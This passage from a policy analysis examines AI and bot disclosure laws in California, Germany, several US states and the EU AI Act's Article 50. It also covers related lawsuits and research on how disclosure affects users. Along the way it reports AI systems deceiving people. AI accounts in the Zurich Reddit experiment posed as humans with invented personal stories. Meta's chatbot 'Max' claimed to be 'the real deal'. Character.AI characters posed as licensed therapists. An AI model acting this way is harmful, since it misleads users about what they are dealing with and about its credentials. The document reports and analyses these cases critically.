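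On 21 June the California Legislature deleted the platforms' duties from the bill and limited it to bots used to influence sales or votes. EFF's lobbying was one reason for the changes, but Industry Insider also reported that Hertzberg had dropped a duty on websites to identify bots after critics said it would burden their operators.

The August amendments narrowed the definition of a bot. Earlier drafts had covered accounts "designed to mimic" a person, and EFF said this would catch parody accounts run by hand. EFF welcomed the new wording because it left out scheduled tweets and holiday auto-replies. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill over the same wording. It wrote on 30 August that most fraudulent operations were probably still largely human, "such as one person running 100 accounts as a full-time job". It wanted the bill to target artificial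 amplification, whatever mix of people and software produced it.

Both groups were right about the definition. It protects human speakers from a law about bots, but many of the worst offenders were people using some software. The Assembly passed the bill 64 to 14 on the day of the Consumers Union letter, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018). The Senate agreed the next day, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on 28 September.

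### No known cases

No public enforcement action or private suit relying on the Act seems to have come to light since July 2019. A complaint that settled early could have gone unnoticed, but a prominent case against a bot operator would probably have drawn attention.

The Act contains no enforcement procedure or penalty of its own. Cooley expected the Attorney General, and perhaps local prosecutors, to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue. They might use the Unfair Competition Law too, but only if they lost money or property. The Act's voting provisions may have no workable remedy. A voter fooled by a bot has usually lost neither money nor property, and the Unfair Competition Law concerns business acts and practices, so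 it may not reach a volunteer or a foreign government running political bots.

Violations are also hard to prove because outsiders see only the posts, while the operator and the platform hold the evidence of automation. A prosecutor has to identify the operator, show that software did substantially all the posting, and prove the operator's state of mind on two points. Perkins Coie adds that it can be hard to know whether the person a bot addresses is in California.

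Even a prosecutor who could prove all this would have little reason to use the Act. Anyone who can show that a seller knowingly deceived buyers about the content of a sales message can usually bring a false advertising case. California's False Advertising Law has the same maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, makes the conduct a misdemeanour, and does not require proof that the seller used a bot.

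The Act may have influenced businesses more through lawyers' advice than through court cases. The law firm Cooley recommended disclosure as the simplest way for businesses to avoid liability. By 2025, disclosure was the industry norm for customer-service bots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025). Companies had other reasons to disclose, such as not annoying their customers, and without a count of how many did so before 2019, nobody can tell how much the Act contributed.

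### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview is a good test of the Act's limits, because hiding the use of AI was part of its design. Members post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and publicly mark the replies that change their minds. Dozens of AI-run accounts took part under invented identities between November 2024 and March 2025. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the forum's users had given informed consent.

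iAfrica reports that, in the draft findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked a changed view. The researchers also wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This second result matters more for disclosure law, because the forum's members came to argue and had every incentive to attack a weak or suspicious reply. The university told 404 Media, for its report *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the results would not be published.

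The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators learned of the experiment's comments only when the researchers told them after the experiment ended, Ho (2025) reported. The moderators then informed the members and complained to the university. Reddit removed the accounts, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The university stood by its ethics approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, Retraction Watch reported.

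The Act would almost certainly not have applied. The researchers did intend to mislead people about who was writing, and an invented story of surviving rape is surely deception about content, but they weren't selling anything. Some of the debates were political, and on Cooley's broad reading a post about race might influence a vote, but the researchers were trying to win arguments on a forum and measure the result. A prosecutor would also have had trouble proving that the accounts were bots. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them, so a defence lawyer could argue that every post was the result of a person.

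### The attempt to widen the Act

Assembly member Lori Wilson's AB 410, introduced in 2025, would have removed the 2018 Act's limit to sales and votes. Its final form would have required a person using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that it disclosed it was a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and did not otherwise try to pass as human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) illustrates the problem with a test by the magazine *WIRED*. Meta labelled its celebrity-style chatbots as AI, but when the magazine asked one called Max whether it was an AI, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" The 2018 Act does not explicitly require a truthful answer.

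The bill also let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation without proving intent or deceptive content, though this was less than the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. A prosecutor could have tested a company's chatbot by talking to it.

EFF objected again, arguing that requiring a notice on every bot, harmful or not, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The Assembly committee's analysis called both points debatable. Drawing on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media moderation, it reasoned that a programmer chooses the words of a scripted bot but nobody chooses the exact words of a generative model, so the model's link to a human speaker is weaker. The analysis conceded that some people tune a model so closely to their own views that its output is effectively their speech. But AB 410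 put the duty on the person using the bot, who has a right not to be forced to speak, whoever or whatever wrote the rest of the message.

Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, defended the narrower 2018 law. It argued that whistleblowers depend on anonymity and might one day use bots to publish what they know. One of its members had built a bot that tweeted whenever surveillance technology appeared on a Bay Area council's agenda.

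The committee's amendments addressed some of these concerns by exempting bots that no reasonable person would mistake for a human and bots under human oversight. The second exemption would probably have covered the Zurich researchers, since they checked their comments before posting. It would also have given anyone using bots to deceive people an easy excuse, because having a person glance at each message takes little effort.

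The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, Microsoft supported it, and by July no one had registered opposition in the Senate. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Bots* (2025) warned of extra court cases, costing about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court. On 29 August 2025 the committee held the bill back from a full Senate vote, and LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists no later action. The legislature passed a law on companion chatbots that year, but the general bot law still has its 2018 wording.

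### Germany's rule without a purpose test

Germany adopted a broader disclosure duty five years before AB 410 failed. The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the 16 federal states that took effect in November 2020, covers automated posts on social networks from accounts that look as though a person runs them. Whoever is responsible for the account must place a clearly legible notice with or before each post, saying that a program created and sent it automatically. The duty applies whether or not the operator meant to deceive anyone, sell anything or sway a vote. It also applies to posts that a person wrote in advance and a program sends out, so it could cover some of the harmless automation that California left alone.

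The treaty also requires social networks to make sure the notices appear. This resembles the duty that EFF helped remove from the California bill, and it creates the same risk, because a network cannot label bots without first deciding which users are human.

The states' media authorities are responsible for enforcing the rule, but their better-known online cases under the treaty concern other duties, such as journalistic care on news-like websites. No penalty for an unlabelled bot is widely known. Like Californian prosecutors, the authorities have difficulty finding out who or what runs an account. They also have limited power over the networks, most of which have European headquarters in Ireland. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian platform law, that a member state cannot impose general duties of that kind on online services based in another member state.

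The German rule would have fitted the Reddit experiment better than California's because it has no purpose test. But it might not have applied either. The researchers worked in Switzerland, in English, on an American site, and because they reviewed each comment, they could have argued that no program had posted anything automatically.

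## Chatbots that must say they are not human

California's 2018 Act applies only to people who use bots to deceive. Since 2024, several states have passed chatbot laws that do not require intent to deceive. Utah and Maine regulate chatbots that businesses use with their customers, while New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship, romance or comfort. Customers on the phone may not know they are talking to software, but people who download a companion app usually do, and may grow attached to it anyway. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) accordingly traces the companion laws less to commercial deception than to other harms.

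| Law | When a notice is due | Reminders | Penalty | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | If a customer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk professional services | None | Up to $2,500 per violation | State consumer protection division; consumers who suffer a loss |
| Maine (2025) | If a reasonable consumer may be misled | None | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation | Attorney general; buyers who lost money or property |
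| New York (November 2025) | Always, for AI companions | Every three hours | Up to $15,000 per day | Attorney general only |
| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Anyone the violation injured |

### Customers and the duty to answer

The Utah Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a customer asked, and licensed professionals to disclose it at the start. A year later, legislators narrowed both duties. Under the current version, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the customer must make a "clear and unambiguous request", and professionals must volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those that involve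 health data or legal advice. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, the amendments also added a safe harbour that bars the state from acting against a business whose AI clearly discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the interaction.

A rule that chatbots must disclose they are AI only when asked helps only people who already suspect it. Such a rule would have produced no disclosures in the Zurich experiment, where users reportedly never raised the possibility of AI. Utah has a stricter rule for mental health chatbots. Under the Utah Legislature's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), they must disclose that they are AI before a user first gets access, again when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks.

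Maine's rule, the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), applies even if the customer doesn't ask whether they are talking to a bot. It also covers "any other computer technology" that could pass for a person, so a scripted phone system can fall under it. DLA Piper points out that a plaintiff need not prove that the bot misled anyone or caused an injury. That mostly helps the attorney general, because the state's general consumer law, the Maine Legislature's *Unfair Trade Practices*, requires private plaintiffs to have bought or leased something and lost money or property as a result. Embarrassment at having confided in a bot is not enough. The attorney general must prove that the conduct was intentional to collect the $10,000 penalty.

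### Companions and the three-hour reminder

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so the law does not cover a chatbot that never asks about feelings unprompted, however attached its users become.

Every user of a covered companion must get a notice at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who opens an app ten times a day for twenty minutes each time spends more than three hours with it but may see only one notice.

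California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a broader definition and a narrower duty. It covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which leaves companies unsure whether general-purpose assistants count, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. But companies must notify adults only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. An app advertised as an AI girlfriend probably fools no reasonable person, so it may never have to notify its adult users. An earlier draft required the three-hour reminder for all users. Limiting it to known minors was one of several changes that led some supporters to abandon the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway, because the test is vague and users can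 sue.

The penalties also work differently. If a court treated a missing notice as one continuing violation, a company that ignored New York's law for a year would face at most about $5.5 million in penalties, however many users it had. In California, it would owe the same amount if about 5,500 plaintiffs each won a claim for one violation. But each plaintiff would have to show an actual injury, and it is hard to say what injury an adult suffers from not seeing a notice.

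### From notices to rules about behaviour

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that companies have tried to write some of the rules themselves, in ways that exempt key products. Alston & Bird found that six more states have passed companion or conversational AI laws that take effect in 2027, and that consumers can sue in two of them, Washington and Oregon.

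The newest laws rely less on notices. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119 (Adam's Law). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that it replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with risk assessments, independent audits and protective default settings, mostly from July 2027. In October New York banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, including suggesting to a child that the chatbot is real (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A notice on the screen would not excuse a bot like Big sis Billie if it told a child it was real. Levy gives the start date as 1 January, while *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) gives June 2027 for the new protections for children.

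China bases its reminders on the user's condition as well as on time. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of its 2026 measures on human-like AI services. The draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were talking to an AI and not a person. A pop-up had to repeat this at first use, at each new login and whenever the provider detected signs of over-dependence, and another had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A guardian had to consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, and a human had to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. None of the four American laws requires a reminder when a user shows signs of dependence. A provider can follow such a rule only by monitoring its users' emotions, which is intrusive, especially where the state can demand the records.

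### Lawsuits about other harms

No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under the notice provisions of the four American laws. State attorneys general are instead using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Their cases allege deception about matters other than whether a chatbot is human.

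On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits share counsel and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). A notice that ChatGPT is software would not address this allegation. Florida's separate suit accuses the company of spurring young people to violence and asks the court to stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

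The case of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, is more closely related to disclosure. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots drew a 14-year-old boy into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. The parties settled in January 2026. Several states opened investigations, and the company later went into bankruptcy. In October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case asking for protections for users in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Such claims deceive users about credentials, and disclosing that the character is an AI corrects only part of the deception. Georgia, Iowa and Idaho address this directly by forbidding operators to knowingly have a chatbot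 claim a mental health licence.

Roose (2024), in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, reported that Character.AI's chats already displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up, and that the boy knew he was not talking to a real person.

### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers onerous. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws on interstate commerce and First Amendment grounds and threatened to withhold federal funding. An executive order can't override state law as an act of Congress can, and this one makes an exception for children's safety. That exception should protect most companion chatbot rules for minors but does not obviously protect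 Maine's or Utah's rules for ordinary customers.

The task force does not seem to have challenged any chatbot notice requirement in court. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 targeted a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. A draft House bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Chatbot notice requirements concern how companies use models, not how they develop them, so they would probably stay enforceable. If they didn't, the Federal Trade Commission's ban on deceptive practices would still apply. DLA Piper reads that ban as requiring disclosure only when customers would not expect a chatbot and its presence would affect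 what they do.

### What people do when they know

A 2019 sales experiment shows why companies may prefer not to disclose their chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a voice chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself as a bot before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when disclosure came late in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

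The finding supports a compulsory rule, because a seller who discloses voluntarily will lose most of those sales to a competitor who doesn't. It also casts doubt on Utah's safe harbour, which relies on sellers to volunteer a fact that drives buyers away. The measured size of the effect is probably out of date, because customers are now far more used to AI, and experience with it reduced the effect even at the time of the study.

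*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found that telling people they are dealing with a bot can leave them worse off. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Some played a person and some a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about their partner or lied. Bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did. This advantage vanished when players knew they faced a bot, and their distrust persisted even as the bot kept cooperating.

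*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. People who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than people who knew it came from AI. These were mostly brief exchanges with strangers, though, so the result may not apply to companion apps, whose users already know they are talking to AI.

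### Reminders and lonely users

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who championed the state's AI companion law, told BTPM that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human. He said a reminder "interrupts that process" before they become attached (*NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors*, 2025).

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) dispute this in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. They argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, so they learn nothing from a reminder, and it may not weaken their attachment. An isolated user may also find it painful to be reminded that their only source of support isn't a person, and that distress could be dangerous if they are already suicidal.

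Vulnerable users are likely to see the most reminders. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The study doesn't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness or the reverse, but a three-hour rule singles out these users in either case.

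Bores has a reasonable reply. If heavy users are the most dependent, they are also the people an interruption could help most, and a moment's discomfort may be worth it if they log off and call a friend. But no one has shown directly that the reminders change behaviour, as his argument requires, or that they cause more than passing distress, as the critics' argument requires. *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* is based on earlier research, not a trial, and the New York and California statutes give no reason for choosing three hours. A good trial would randomly assign companion users to timed reminders or none, and track their mood, time in the app and contact with other people for several weeks. It could also compare wordings, since California's reminder tells minors both to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and telling them to take a break may do more good.

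### Whose speech the notices burden

These laws usually require a company to state a short fact about its own product. Such notices have a good chance of being upheld under *Zauderer*, the lenient US test for factual commercial disclosures. They also pose little threat to anonymity, because regulators can check the chatbot itself.

Some parts of these laws are easier to attack. SB 243 also makes platforms warn that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is closer to an opinion than a fact. New York's companion law applies to anyone who provides a companion, with no exception for free or artistic projects. A writer who released an interactive character with a memory and a curious personality would have to interrupt the fiction every day to say that the character isn't human. New York's new ban on certain features goes further, because it controls what a character may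 say to a teenager as well as what the company must add.

Trying to treat children differently places a larger burden on users. SB 243 protected minors only if the operator knew their age, which gave companies a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes that incentive by making operators determine every user's age or give everyone the children's version. Phone apps can rely on an age bracket passed on by the operating system. For websites, Eichen and Leong expect the standard to come from California's proposed social media rules, which would not accept a user's word but would accept a face scan, a government ID or a cryptographic proof of age. Because the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, adults may have to show their face or a document before asking one about abortion or a political protest. A cryptographic proof would avoid this, much as personhood credentials would,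 but the proposed rules only permit it, so a company may choose the face scan instead.

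## The EU AI Act's transparency duties

The European Union put its main AI disclosure rules into Article 50 of the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas American states have spread theirs across many narrow laws. Article 50 contains four duties, and one system can trigger several of them. For example, the maker of a chatbot that also draws pictures must tell users that they are talking to an AI and embed a marking in each picture. A company that uses the chatbot to make a deepfake and publishes it must label it.

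| Duty | Who owes it | Exemptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | The AI is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-made or AI-altered audio, images, video and text | Provider | Routine editing; minor changes to the user's material | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when a system infers their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | Purely personal use | 2 August 2026 |
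| Label deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Purely personal use; text with human review and editorial responsibility; a lighter rule for art and satire | 2 August 2026 |

All four duties also have an exception for systems that authorities may legally use against crime, such as an AI undercover agent. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.

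The December date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which the Official Journal published on 24 July, nine days before Article 50 began to apply. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, but its only concession on Article 50 was to give existing generators four more months to start marking their output. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned businesses not to mistake this for a general extension.

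Much of what Article 50 means in practice comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 20 July. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) told clients in July to treat the English text as definitive anyway. The translations were on the Commission's website by 5 November.

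### Notices from chatbots and cameras

Providers can choose how to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but the European Commission does not accept a line in the terms of service, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI. One prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough. Companion apps and services for vulnerable people are likely to need repeated reminders. Any system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, a requirement the chatbot Big sis Billie would probably have failed.

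A provider may skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission reads this exemption so narrowly that it rarely applies to consumer products. There must be almost no doubt that people would recognize the AI, and a provider cannot rely on the exemption if the system is open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others who might be fooled. The Commission would exempt a coding assistant available only to professional developers and characters in a single-player video game, but not a helpdesk chatbot or a robot pet that closely resembles a live animal.

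The duty covers only direct interaction with an AI. It does not cover simple rule-based replies, though Maine's law might. It also does not cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent. The Zurich researchers reviewed their Reddit comments, so this rule might not have applied to them either.

The third duty requires deployers to tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, or uses that data to sort them into categories such as age or sex. In one of the European Commission's examples, cameras sort visitors to an exhibition into age groups, and the organiser posts a notice at each entrance. The notice doesn't have to explain why the organiser wants this information, although data protection law may require that separately. Giving notice doesn't make a banned system lawful, and the Act bans most emotion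 recognition at work and in schools. The duty restricts speech very little, because deployers only have to disclose their own monitoring.

### Marking and the code of practice

The marking duty has the widest reach because it applies to nearly everything a generator makes for people to see, hear or read. Providers must also make available a way for people outside the company to detect the marking. Free and open-source systems have to comply too. Computer code does not need a marking. The exemption for routine editing covers spelling corrections, translations, the removal of red-eye and the blurring of faces. But the European Commission requires a marking for an AI summary, a swapped face, or a picture whose meaning has changed because a person was removed from it.

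Article 50 requires markings to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and finished in June 2026, therefore asks providers to combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Free-form text can't carry embedded metadata, so simpler requirements apply to it. Providers who sign the code must offer detection tools, generally free of charge, and have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies. The code also sets out how deployers should label content, and the EU has designed icons they can use.

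About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By 18 November there were 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

Signing the code has practical advantages. Signatories can point to it to show that they comply, while other companies must prove to the authorities that their own methods are adequate, if necessary by comparing them with the code measure by measure. The European Commission also expects to send non-signatories more requests for information, and authorities may reduce a signatory's fine because of its commitments. Signatories can still be investigated, however, and the code does not cover chatbot notices.

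The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presents signing as a continuation of Google's work on the C2PA standard and its own watermark, SynthID. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) likewise traces Meta's commitment to the labelling approach it announced in February 2024. Both companies would probably have marked much of their output without the law. The code could make more difference to smaller firms, which had done less, but someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator whose provider ignores it.

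### One picture, two speakers

The labelling duty depends on what counts as a deepfake. Under the Act, a deepfake must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented person can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The deployer's intentions do not affect whether content counts as a deepfake.

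Small edits are harder to classify. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) illustrates the difficulty of deciding where legitimate processing ends with a group photo altered so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. The European Commission has since said that cosmetic adjustments, or deleting a passer-by from the background, will often be too minor to matter, but that context counts. Added smiles would probably be harmless in a staff newsletter but misleading in a news report about a tense summit.

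Suppose a company that sells flood barriers asks an image generator for a photorealistic picture of the river Maas flooding the centre of Maastricht, and posts it on its public page as an advertisement. The generator's provider must put a marking in the file. The company is a deployer because it chose to use AI for its business. The employee who typed the prompt has no separate duty. The picture is a deepfake because the city is recognisable, the flood is plausible, and people scrolling past could take it for a news photograph.

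The company therefore has to label the picture. The European Commission allows a lighter form of disclosure for evidently creative works, but not for purely commercial ones. People must be able to see the label when they first see the picture, without clicking anything or using special software, so the provider's marking does not meet this requirement. A platform's labelling tool is sufficient only if its label is equally clear.

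A resident of Maastricht then crops out the label and reposts the picture. The AI Act requires nothing of her, because she did not use an AI system to make it. Even if she had generated an identical picture herself, she would not have to label it as long as she posted it for purely personal reasons. The provider's marking might then be the only sign that the flood never happened. If she regularly earned money from her account, the Commission would treat her as a professional, and she would have to label the pictures she generated for the account.

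Her post may well alarm more people than the advertisement did. But the exemption has a good justification, because without it authorities would have to police what millions of private people post. Other laws, such as defamation law, still apply to her.

Under the final guidelines, nobody has to label an image, recording or video generated before 2 August 2026, even if it appears later. The flood-barrier company could legally post an unlabelled picture at Christmas that it had generated in July 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the duty depends on the date of publication.

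### What image generators did before the duty

Many providers had a lot of work left before the marking duty began. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators. Ten of them, including ChatGPT and Midjourney, ran on their makers' own models. Thirty came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The other ten were on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

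The researchers prompted each generator for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. If it would not produce the Trump image, they prompted it for an image of the river Maas flooding Maastricht instead. They then read each system's documentation and any public code, inspected the images' metadata, and ran the available watermark detectors on them.

They found markings in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies with their own models used markings, compared with 11 of the other 40. Twelve systems used metadata, and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, which is roughly the code of practice's current standard for providers.

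Watermarks often disappeared between the model and the app. Many apps ran on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which used an open-source watermarking tool, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in the output of many of these apps. The Act makes the app's provider responsible for marking the output. The provider may rely on the model developer's marking but must make sure it is there.

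Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems could add one, but five of these let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription, leaving four (8%) that always labelled their images. This figure is a poor measure of compliance with the law as the Commission now interprets it, because the duty to label a deepfake falls on whoever uses the generator professionally rather than on its provider.

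The 38% figure could be slightly too low, since the audit would have missed any secret watermark without a public detector. But it is also generous, because it includes metadata that a screenshot would remove. The later study of four platforms found markings far more often, but it used popular tools, and the 2025 audit found most of its gaps among lesser-known apps. Repeating the audit in 2027 with the same 50 systems would show how much had changed since the duty began.

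### Four months of enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can file a complaint.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. According to Ropes & Gray, it is also responsible for systems inside very large platforms or search engines. The AI Office would therefore check the markings in ChatGPT or Gemini, while national authorities would check apps that run on another company's model. The 2025 audit found far fewer markings in such apps. It also found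 that only three of the 40 providers whose locations it compared were based in the EU. National authorities therefore have the harder job, since many of the companies are outside their borders.

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Italy gave market surveillance to its national cybersecurity agency that September. Other countries took longer, and the preamble to the Omnibus lists delays in setting up national governance as one reason complying with the Act was harder than expected.

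It is too early to judge enforcement by the number of fines. As of 5 December 2026, three of the duties had applied for four months, and the marking duty for existing generators for three days. An authority must gather evidence and hear the company before it can impose a fine, so even a quick investigation might not have finished. Ropes & Gray warns that national authorities may interpret Article 50 differently.

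### Satirists and unnamed writers

Professional satirists and artists must label deepfakes, but the Act lets them do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for example with a notice before a film begins. This option is only for work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so the audience must be able to recognise the genre from its style or setting. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

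An absurd picture of a minister would easily qualify. A deadpan fake press conference probably would not, and a clear label at the start would ruin the joke, which depends on viewers believing it for half a minute. But that kind of satire is also the most likely to deceive people once somebody reposts it without its context, which is the best argument for the rule. Amateur satirists don't have to label anything, so the burden falls on magazines, broadcasters and comedians who earn a living from their clips.

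AI-generated text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and check the facts. Correcting the grammar or approving the text after a quick look is not enough, and a substantial AI edit after the review cancels the exemption. The European Commission also says the name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy for the public to find, though the Act itself requires only that someone hold the responsibility.

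This favours named publishers. A newspaper already prints its details and can rely on its existing editorial procedures. A woman who used AI to draft a paid newsletter about corruption in her town, and wrote under a pseudonym, would have to either publish her details or label her work as AI-generated, even if she checked every fact. The label might lead some readers to dismiss her work. The exemption for personal use would not protect her, because she would earn money from the newsletter regularly. She might be able to avoid this choice, because the Commission accepts the details of a "function" in place of a person's name. An entry such as "the editor", with an email address, might be enough, but the guidelines don't specify whether a one-person newsletter can do this.

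She is better off than Margaret McIntyre was in Ohio, since she can keep her pseudonym by accepting a label or by writing without AI. Unpaid anonymous bloggers are better off still, because their writing is normally personal use and needs no label. The greater danger for the newsletter writer is that an investigation unmasks her, a risk Lamo and Calo described. An official she has criticised could complain that her articles are unlabelled AI text, and the authority would find it hard to check whether she had reviewed them without learning who she was. The Commission could reduce this risk by stating that a pseudonym and a working contact address satisfy the exemption.

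The marking duty is easier to reconcile with anonymity. The European Commission says markings should record how someone made the content rather than who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

California's AI Transparency Act, which became operative in the same month as Article 50, puts no duties on speakers. Neither the flood-barrier company nor the resident of Maastricht would have to label the picture under it, so it needs no exemptions for satire or editors. Its rule for large platforms could help viewers of the resident's repost from January 2027, as long as the marking survived. California's marking duty is narrower than the EU's because it does not cover text. Its daily penalties are also small for a large company, whereas an EU fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could reach billions of euros.

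## The text watermark in Claude

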